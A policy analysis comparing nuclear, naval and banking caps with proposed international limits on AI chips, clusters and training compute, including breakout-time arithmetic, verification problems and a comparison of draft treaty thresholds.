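The parties could have replaced the caps on centrifuges and enriched uranium with one weighted total by writing an exchange rate between them into the text. At the JCPOA's level of protection, the formula makes every 100 kg of low-enriched uranium gas equivalent to about 340 IR-1 centrifuges. But this rate would become inaccurate if Iran's centrifuges improved, and a single total would let Iran shift to the combinations at either end of the table, which are less resilient. It also would not limit secret plants or research on better centrifuges.

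Iran also objected to using breakout time as the basis for a limit. The 2013 interim agreement referred to an enrichment programme matched to Iran's "practical needs". In Global Issues' *Zarif Reveals Iran's Proposal for Ensuring Against "Breakout"* (2014), Zarif refuses to redefine those needs and criticises American demands to base centrifuge numbers on breakout time. A cap on breakout time would have required Iran to accept a limit defined by how quickly it could produce the material for a bomb it denied wanting. Caps on centrifuges and kilograms of enriched uranium let each side describe the same numbers in its own way.

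A cap on total enrichment capacity is a more practical compromise, because it allows trades between types of centrifuge but not between centrifuges and uranium. Einhorn's example is a cap of 3,600 SWU a year, which would permit 4,000 IR-1s or 900 of the stronger IR-2ms. A proposal in The Guardian's *A compromise proposal for nuclear talks with Iran* (2014) would have held capacity constant while Iran installed newer centrifuges, much as the JCPOA later did for years 11 to 13. Arms Control Wonk (2014) noted that Iran would have to time each new batch to the destruction of the IR-1s it replaced. In June 2025, Kelsey Davenport revived the idea in the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment*, arguing that Iran was unlikely to go back to relying on IR-1s.

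The effectiveness of a cap on enrichment capacity depends largely on how Iran would stay under it. According to FPRI, Iran first suggested running its centrifuges more slowly, which it could quickly undo, and American officials suggested restricting the gas that went into them. FPRI considered both weaker than dismantling machines. Even under a fixed capacity, advanced centrifuges would make a secret plant easier to hide because it would need fewer of them.

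### Zero enrichment as the single limit

The simplest cap is zero enrichment. Inspectors would not have to estimate the output of an IR-1 centrifuge, and Iran could not drift over the limit by a few kilograms. Michael Singh, a former official on President George W. Bush's National Security Council, argued for this in *The Case for Zero Enrichment in Iran*, published by the Arms Control Association. A state allowed to enrich may also mine, convert and stockpile uranium and make centrifuges, so inspectors have to check for diversion at every step. If Iran agreed to import its reactor fuel instead, detecting any of these activities would be a warning.

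The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that opposed the JCPOA, argues that partial limits also tend to loosen. FDD (2026) says that the 2013 concession of "token enrichment" laid the groundwork for the 2015 deal, and that Iran could wait for a more lenient American president after January 2029. FDD's *8 Reasons Why the U.S. Must Maintain a Ban on Iran's Uranium* (2025) adds that any remaining supply chain would let Iran secretly get past all the caps.

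These arguments about verification are good as long as inspectors have access. The Security Council's ban on Iranian enrichment came back into force in September 2025, yet FDD itself says that verification is impossible because the IAEA has so little access. A ban on enrichment alone would also leave centrifuges in storage. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter article, supposes that Iran could install six cascades a month of machines producing 6 SWU a year each, and puts breakout at four to five months. At that rate of installation, the idealised formula gives about 3.3 months starting from the JCPOA's caps and 4.4 months starting with no running machines and no enriched uranium, so a ban would add about a month. To add more time, the ban would also have to cover stored machines, components and workshops, which would make it several limits again.

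Demanding zero enrichment can also leave Iran with a larger programme if it refuses. Davenport writes that the demand appears to have contributed to the American rejection of a 2005 Iranian proposal to cap the programme at 164 centrifuges, or one cascade. By May 2025 Iran had 125 cascades, about two-thirds of them made up of advanced machines. Singh thought the Iranian public would accept tighter limits. He cites a 2013 poll in which only 6 percent named continued enrichment as a top concern, though 96 percent in the same poll said the right to advance a nuclear programme was worth the cost of sanctions. A ban on enrichment would be easier to verify than partial caps, but no government has persuaded Iran to sign a permanent one in twenty years of demands.

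### Missile launchers and warheads

Older agreements show what can go wrong when negotiators limit one quantity but not another. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, the first American–Soviet limits on long-range nuclear missiles, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, it froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

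The United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, in 1970. By 1975 it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, in silos built for single-warhead missiles. Together they carried 1,650 warheads but still counted as 550 launchers under SALT I. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s and eventually put up to ten warheads on its largest missile, the SS-18.

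SALT I did not cause the move to MIRVs, which the United States had already flight-tested in 1968, partly to get through Soviet missile defences. Launchers were the obvious unit to limit because satellites could count silos but not the warheads under a nose cone. In 1970 each side offered a MIRV ban on terms the other would not accept. The Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviets wanted to ban production but not flight tests. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would mean.

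SALT II, signed on 18 June 1979, set nested limits. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. At most 1,320 of these could be MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those, at most 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 of the MIRVed missiles could be based on land. To make the sub-limits checkable, the treaty counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments broadly kept to it until the United States abandoned its limits in 1986.

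The first START treaty, signed on 31 July 1991, finally capped warheads. It allowed each side 6,000 on at most 1,600 missiles and bombers, with sub-limits of 4,900 on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on heavy land-based missiles and 1,100 on mobile ones. Each side could still shift weapons to bombers, because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. Negotiators accepted this partly because bombers are slow and poorly suited to a surprise attack.

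Later treaties had fewer limits, which supports the case for choosing one quantity well. New START, signed in 2010 and in force until February 2026, capped deployed warheads at 1,550, deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. It had no sub-limits on types of missile, so each side could decide the make-up of its force. Once a treaty caps warheads, it matters less which missiles carry them. But by 2010 inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on a chosen missile, which neither side would have allowed in 1972. Governments often cannot yet count the quantity they care about most, and if they limit something countable instead, they usually need a second limit too.

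### Cruisers between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 offers a rough comparison within one agreement. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited both the size of each battleship, to 35,000 tons, and the total battleship tonnage of each fleet. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

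Battleships stayed within the treaty's cap on their total, and building them nearly stopped for more than a decade. Cruisers had no such cap and their numbers grew, with the size limit for each ship becoming a standard design. Britain and Australia built 13 County-class cruisers of about 10,000 tons, and Japan built eight ships that it declared at that size. In 1929 the US Congress authorised 15 more cruisers on top of the eight it had approved in 1924. The treaty was not the only reason for these trends. Britain had trade routes to protect, the American and Japanese navies were planning for a war in the Pacific, and governments were glad to save money on battleships.

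After a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers, the London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930 set cruiser totals for Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan could have 108,400 tons of cruisers with 8-inch guns, in no more than 12 ships, and another 100,450 tons with guns up to 6.1 inches. It designed the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, so the ships counted in the lighter category. The turrets could be replaced with 8-inch ones, and Japan did this in 1939 and 1940, after it had left the treaty system. The United States replied to the Mogami with the Brooklyn class, which also had fifteen guns. The added limit had stopped one substitution but encouraged another, smaller one.

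### The Basel leverage ratio

Bank regulators have added a second limit as a backstop. A bank's capital, which is money from its owners plus its retained profits, absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. Since 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, has asked banks to hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets. A loan to a company might count at its full value, a safe mortgage at 20 percent and a bond of the bank's own government at zero.

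Risk weights can be wrong, and large banks often calculate them with their own models. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks reported healthy risk-weighted ratios while borrowing heavily, partly because highly rated mortgage securities carried low weights and then lost far more than those weights implied. The Basel III standards of December 2010 added the leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights. It requires a bank's best-quality capital, Tier 1, to equal at least 3 percent of its total exposure, including derivatives and some commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet.

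Suppose a bank has exposure A and an average risk weight w. Under Basel III it needs Tier 1 capital of 6 percent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent, so its requirement is

K = max(0.085 · w · A, 0.03 · A)

The leverage ratio determines the requirement when w is below 0.03/0.085, or about 35 percent. Above that, the risk-weighted rule sets a higher requirement, so the leverage ratio does not bind.

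Critics object that the leverage ratio rewards banks for taking more risk when their assets are so safe that it requires more capital than the risk-weighted rule. A bank with €100 billion of mortgages weighted at 20 percent needs €1.7 billion of capital under the risk-weighted rule and €3 billion under the leverage ratio. It could swap about €19 billion of the mortgages for company loans weighted at 100 percent without needing any more capital. The leverage ratio also makes it expensive to do low-risk business such as holding government bonds or deposits at the central bank. The US Federal Reserve temporarily excluded both from the calculation in 2020, when its response to the pandemic was filling banks with them. In 2025, American regulators loosened the stricter version of the ratio that applies to the largest banks.

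The incentive lasts only until the average risk weight passes 35 percent, when the risk-weighted rule takes over again. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, a European Central Bank working paper, found that European banks with little capital relative to their size did take somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than offset this and made the banks less likely to get into distress. The data come from before the rule took full effect, so they are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size. Any backstop that binds in ordinary years changes behaviour that nobody meant it to change, which matches the American experience.

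### Substitution and cheating

The missile builders, navies and banks in these cases mostly did what the rules allowed. They stayed under the cap and expanded something it did not count, which is lawful substitution. The interwar navies also cheated, by exceeding the cap and hiding it. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers declared at 10,000 tons were more than a thousand tons heavier, and rival navies had no way to weigh them.

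A second limit works better against substitution than against cheating. A government that substitutes wants other governments to see that it complies, and it usually doesn't hide its new ships or warheads. If the parties cap the substitute, the government has to stop adding to it or violate the agreement. A government that cheats has already accepted the risk of violating the agreement, so a second limit stops it only if the second quantity is harder to falsify than the first. A cap on total cruiser tonnage would not have exposed the overweight ships, because the total would have included the same false weights. The cap on the number of heavy cruisers was more useful, because a navy can lie about a ship's weight much more easily than about its existence.

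Spending money on inspection, as Acton proposed, does more against a hidden plant than spending it on another cap. The Iran deal needed both inspection and caps, because Iran could have built up uranium openly with its permitted machines and could also have made machines in secret.

Negotiators have usually added the second limit late. Eight years passed between the Washington and London treaties, and more than twenty between the first Basel standards and the leverage ratio. A binding cap on missile warheads took effect in December 1994, when START entered into force, 22 years after SALT I. By then each side had thousands of warheads to give up. A loose cap on warheads per missile would have required smaller concessions in 1972, before the Soviet Union had deployed any MIRVs, but the United States was years ahead and was reluctant to give up its lead.

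## How chip, cluster and training-compute limits fail, separately and together

An AI agreement could fail in the same ways as a naval treaty or the Iran deal. A party could hide some of what the agreement counts, inspectors could measure it wrongly, or developers could obey the cap and expand something outside it. The three quantities that proposals usually cap have rough counterparts in the Iran deal. Chips correspond to centrifuges, and training compute corresponds to separative work. A cluster limit resembles the limit on sites because both affect whether outsiders can see the work.

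### Chips

A chip count measures how much computing a state or company could do in a given time. Inspectors can check it by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Manufacturers could also build chips that report their own location, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe both methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for hidden data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and a covert site may be hard to find.

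A state could cheat by smuggling chips, which leaves no sales records for investigators to follow. It could also stockpile them before a treaty took effect, or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, MIRI, 2026) predicts that new chips will be much easier to track than those already sold. The Iran deal had a similar gap, since outsiders never established how many IR-2m centrifuges Iran had built.

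Inspectors could also count every chip and still misjudge capacity unless the parties had agreed on a numerical precision, since an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Slow memory or slow links between chips can stop a system from using its full speed, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

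Manufacturers have already replaced restricted chips with lawful substitutes. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of fast chips that could exchange data above a set rate. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. The United States restricted those too a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

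A chip count also doesn't show how the chips are used. The same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one, and a cap on their number applies equally to both uses.

### Clusters

Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. The order counted only machines in a single data centre connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

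Outsiders can detect large clusters without anybody's permission. A data centre with 100,000 chips draws as much power as a small city, takes up a lot of land and gives off heat, so satellites and grid operators will notice it. But a cluster of a few hundred chips could fit unnoticed in an ordinary building. Inspectors who found one would have to work out which chips were connected and how fast the connections were, and the owner could change the cabling after they left.

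The main weakness of cluster limits is that they assume chips must sit together. Owners can obey the limit by building clusters just under the threshold, and developers are learning to spread training over separate sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from modelling that a well-funded developer could exceed current training-compute thresholds using clusters too small to need registration under existing proposals. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and limits on memory. Cloud companies would struggle to detect a run split between several of them unless they shared information, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

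Nobody has shown that distributed training can match the largest centralised runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an earlier judgement that it is "unclear" whether distributed training can do so, but predicts that the trend will disadvantage governments that rely on seeing clusters. A violator evading a cluster limit, however, only has to exceed the training-compute limit, which could be far below what the largest data centres can do.

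Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can leave each group of chips. A group could still serve users, whose questions and answers take little bandwidth, but could not efficiently train a model together with other groups. Inspectors would need physical access to check the limit.

### Training compute

The parties care about how capable a model will be, and training compute tracks that more closely than chips or clusters do. Some domestic laws already use training-compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties on developers who use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

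The developer knows best how much compute a training run used. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a cloud company can check this from the number of chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data. When a state trains models on its own chips, there is no independent company to check. Inspectors can tell from a trace of uranium on a wipe cloth how far it was enriched, but a finished model is a file of numbers with no record of how many operations produced it.

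This makes false reporting the obvious way to cheat. Honest developers could also report different figures, because there was no standard way to measure training compute when Heim and Koessler wrote. They thought the details unimportant, since training compute was growing about fourfold a year and small errors would soon be irrelevant. That is reasonable for a rule that triggers paperwork but less so for a ban, because a developer just under the limit would have good reason to choose the method that gave the lowest figure.

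The parties would also have to decide which computation counts. The EU Act's preamble includes pre-training (the main run, on large amounts of data), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning (further training on an existing model). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and many companies repeat it on the same model. Yet they report that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Under their rule, a model counted at 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one that used 5 × 10²⁵ or more.

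Their case for ignoring later training has since weakened. Ho, Denain and colleagues found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers train these models further to work through a problem at length before answering, so more of the models' ability comes from training that a count of pre-training compute leaves out.

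Developers can also lawfully stay under a training limit by building on earlier work. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation each time somebody uses the model. The last is called inference scaling, where inference means running a finished model. In a hypothetical example, the paper suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model could make many attempts at each problem. The reduction will vary by task. The paper also surveyed existing laws with training thresholds and found that none imposes any duty related to inference.

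Limits on chips and clusters could cover part of this gap. Barnett argues that if inference becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computation, dangerous inference may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

### The time to a forbidden total

The breakout formula has a close parallel in AI training. Suppose an agreement forbids training a model with more than C FLOP. The time a developer would need to reach that total is

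T = (C − B) / (N · s · u)

where B is the work already banked in an existing model that the developer can continue training, N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieves. Heim and Koessler give the basic multiplication. An A100, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed, and a run's total is that figure times the number of chips.

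At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in total. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 40 percent utilisation, nothing banked | 29 days |
| Utilisation is 60 percent | 19 days |
| The state has another 10,000 hidden chips | 14 days |
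| The developer starts from a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 290 days |

Outsiders have to estimate utilisation, just as they had to estimate the output of the IR-1 centrifuge in Iran. In both cases, an error in the estimate changes every result in proportion.

The same arithmetic shows how a chip count can back up a limit on training. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation can do about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A state with that many chips that falsified all its training reports could exceed a 10²⁵ FLOP limit by at most a factor of about twelve that year. The parties would have to cap the state at about 800 chips to make the training limit redundant. A cap of 10,000 only limits the size of a violation, but that limit does not depend on what the state reports.

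Inspectors can tighten this bound by checking what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and it resembles the accounting of nuclear material. A data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. That is 8 percent of the hours that 10,000 H100s have in a year, so inspectors would have to verify more than 92 percent of them. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to more than 99 percent.

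A smaller stock of chips therefore makes the training limit easier to check and slower to break. Verification would still be hard, because inspectors would need to rerun some of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart call that a tall order and say most of their verification mechanisms need years of development.

Banked work is a bigger problem in AI than in uranium. Iran could ship uranium abroad or dilute it, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A model can be copied any number of times, and the largest openly available ones take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. When a developer publishes a model, everyone who downloads it starts with the same banked work.

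The training-compute limit also has to be well below the level the parties fear. If they feared what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could do and set the cap there, a developer could lawfully stop just short of it, then reach it within days. If they set the cap at 10²⁵, a developer with 10,000 H100s and a model already at the limit would need about 260 days to reach 10²⁶. That delay is the nearest equivalent to Iran's breakout time.

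### Which causes hit one limit and which hit all

The next table sets the main causes of failure against the three limits.

| Cause | Chip count | Cluster limit | Training-compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False training reports | Holds, and bounds the total | Holds | Fails |
| More computation at the time of use | Bounds it | Bounds it at each site | Does not apply |
| Distributed training | Holds | Fails | Still applies, but is harder to check |
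| Hidden chips | Fails | Fails if the hidden clusters are large | Fails for runs on those chips |
| Cheaper algorithms | Allows more capability | Allows more capability | Allows more capability |
| Withdrawal | Ends, but leaves the state with few chips | Ends, but the state must connect its chips | Ends, with no delay |

The chip limit is the most robust of the three. False reports and distributed training each defeat one of the other limits but not this one, which is a reason to combine all three. It is also the only limit whose effect would clearly outlast the agreement. A state that left an AI agreement with 10,000 chips would have only 10,000 until it bought or made more.

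The other limits depend on the chip count, so hidden chips are especially damaging. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and marks which could cause or worsen others. Untracked chips worsen the risks from distributed training and algorithmic progress, because they give unmonitored developers more hardware to exploit both. If people learn to tamper with chip monitoring, states may refuse international verification, which would weaken monitoring further. These links are Barnett's judgement, and nobody has measured how strong they are, but Iran's withdrawal of access after 2021 had similar effects.

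Adding more limits on compute would not help much against causes that affect all the limits at once. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose technical controls on chips, supply-chain tracking and legal restrictions, and compare the three to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is removed. In the terms used for Iran's limits, they are describing complementary measures.

### Cheaper algorithms as a shared cause

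Parties may never withdraw or hide chips, but algorithms improve every year. Developers find better ways to choose data, design models and train them, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute. Physics fixes the separative work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium, but the compute needed for a dangerous model falls while the agreement is in force, which weakens all three limits at once.

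Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls differ widely. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI found that it halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects two similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

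Newer estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C. They then related the score to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute raises a model's score, and b rises as algorithms improve. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. They were suited to estimating k because each family used one training recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

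The result is sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives fourfold progress, and using only the Llama 3.1 family gives twentyfold. Across all three families, the range is from no progress to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got about ninefold progress, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

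MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. For each level of a benchmark index, it fits a trend over time to the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. Its author expected a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

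A critic commenting on the full post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that the results were too scattered to be reliable, ranging from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold. Later models may also have trained on material close to the benchmarks. When the author dropped two models the critic had singled out, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic and the author disagreed less than they had thought. The critic predicted that the compute needed for one benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. The low and high estimates also measure partly different things, since the older ones cover only pre-training and MIRI's includes everything later developers learn from earlier models.

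The next table applies these rates to the margin described above, where the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the feared capability initially needs 10²⁶. Warning time is how long 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would take to bring a model at the cap up to the feared capability. It starts at 260 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Warning after one year | H100s that could do the whole run in a year, after two years |
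|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 116 days | 2,000 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, 2012 to 2023 | 68 days | 880 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 19 days | 220 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | None | 31 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | None | 2 |

At first, the whole training run would occupy about 7,900 H100s for a year. If progress cuts the compute needed sixfold each year, a tenfold margin lasts about 15 months, after which a developer could train the model the parties fear without breaking the training limit. The parties would have to lower the cap every year to keep their warning time, and smaller clusters would start to matter.

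The higher rows probably overstate the danger for a limit that holds everywhere. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can use a strong model to produce training data for a weaker one. Developers can't learn from the feared model if nobody has built it.

A cap on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, by extrapolating from experiments, that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If that is right, algorithmic progress depends more on growing compute budgets than on passing time, and holding compute constant would slow it too. The evidence stops at 2023, before reasoning models, so relying on it to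 set a cap would be risky.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks governments should not rely on training compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number. Better data, later training and inference can all make up for a smaller training run. Developers would also be likely to game vague rules for counting FLOP.

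Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But the two differ less in training compute than in size, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon 180B used about five times as much training compute, although it has 22 times as many parameters. The example still supports Hooker, because the model trained with less compute did better, but it is weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest.

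Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with capability, which correlates with danger, but each correlation is loose. They still defend compute thresholds as a first filter, because developers can estimate training compute before a run begins and cannot easily cut it without making the model worse. A threshold also exempts small companies, since they put the computing cost of a 10²⁶ run at about $70 million in 2024. Regulators would then evaluate the models above the threshold and use the results to decide what safeguards to require.

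That is a good answer to Hooker for domestic regulation, where wrongly triggering the limit means some testing and paperwork for a company. It does not work for a treaty that bans training above a limit. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should generally not settle which safeguards a developer must adopt. A ban would forbid some harmless models and permit some dangerous ones, with no evaluation afterwards to correct the error. Advocates of a ban therefore need a different argument. Barnett argues that governments cannot verify that a developer has deleted a dangerous model, so they have to stop its training before anybody knows exactly what it can do.

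Later work has answered some of Hooker's points and strengthened others. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so compute remains a useful guide to capability among models that use similar methods. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that the thresholds are imperfect, but defends them as an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems early and proposes legal fixes for the gaps. *Beyond Training* describes a more detailed proposal for defining, measuring and updating the EU threshold, which partly answers the complaint about vague counting but leaves enforcement for inference as an open problem.

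Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to loosen gradually. That was a fair description at threefold progress a year, but at sixfold, a compute threshold loses most of its value as a guide to capability within two years unless someone revises it.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, along with an index combining several measures. A moving threshold would work as a filter, because it would keep picking out the leading models. In a ban, however, the limit would rise as developers used more compute, when algorithmic progress calls for lowering it. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before.

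### Limits on something other than compute

A limit on measured capabilities would not weaken as algorithms improved, and it would apply whether a model was trained at one site or fifty. It would also cover capabilities gained through fine-tuning and inference, if the testers used the model as a determined user would. In these respects, it would be less likely than another compute limit to fail when the chip, cluster and training-compute limits fail.

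A capability limit has other weaknesses. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of, and because the tests come after the model is built. Inspectors would also need to know that the model they tested was the one in use. Secure hardware could help prove this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government. Hidden chips also defeat a capability limit, because inspectors cannot test a model they don't know about, and so does withdrawal. A capability limit therefore works better as a cross-check on the compute limits, showing when a permitted amount of training has begun to produce more capable models than the parties expected.

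Limits on research would act on the shared cause directly. Barnett thinks governments would need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. There are relatively few leading researchers, so inspectors could track and interview them, and would probably notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret project. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, governments may refuse to open classified programmes, and watching people would be much less useful if AI systems could do research themselves. A ban on publishing or pursuing certain ideas would also be harder to define than a limit on the number of chips, and would stop some beneficial work.

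A research limit could not replace a compute cap. Ho and colleagues' central estimates are that the capability score of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, and that better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3 with compute held constant. A perfect compute cap would therefore leave more than half of the growth, and a perfect research limit would leave most of the rest. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the split is very uncertain, but stopping progress altogether would still take both limits.

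Evidence of compliance with each limit could also come from more varied sources. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. An engineer who worked on a secret run could reveal it even if the state had falsified its chip register, cluster declarations and training reports.

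## Draft AI agreements that set several compute limits at once

Most proposed AI agreements that include numbers limit more than one quantity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international rules on advanced AI. Four of them give numbers, and three of those four limit both the computation used for training and the speed of the hardware.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, goes furthest because it includes the full text of a treaty, with commentary. It uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The other three are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre; and the proposal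 by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which gives a number only for its cap on training compute.

### Thresholds in proposals and laws

The table compares the four proposals with three laws. A ban forbids the activity above the threshold, while licensing, monitoring and reporting rules allow it with conditions.

| Source | Training compute (FLOP) | Further training of a finished model | Hardware speed (FLOP per second) |
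|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴, monitoring above 10²² | Ban above 10²³ | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁵ | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁷, licence above 10²⁵ | Licence for changes that raise capability, with no number | Ban above 10¹⁹, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | Ban above 10²⁷, licence above 10²⁵ | None | Ban above 10²⁰, licence above 10¹⁸ |
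| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | Report above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report for clusters above 10²⁰ |
| EU AI Act | Safety evaluation above 10²⁵ | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶ | None | None |

The compute thresholds in the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because the drafters disagree about how close existing models are to being dangerous.

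None of the three laws bans training runs, however large. SB 53, for example, punishes violations with fines of up to $1 million, but a developer that files the required reports can train as large a model as it can afford. Of the three, only the American order paired a training threshold with a cluster threshold. The international caps were still proposals when Koopmanschap and Barten compared them in 2026. Scher and colleagues say the political will to adopt theirs does not yet exist.

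A limit on computing speed can back up a limit on total training compute only if the speed limit is low enough relative to the training limit. The next table gives the time that hardware running at the speed limit would need to reach the training limit. If that time is long, the speed limit still gives some protection when a developer lies about its training.

| Source | Total | Speed | Time at full speed |
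|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ | 12 days |
| Aguirre, licence thresholds | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 116 days |
| Scher and colleagues, training ban and cluster limit | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
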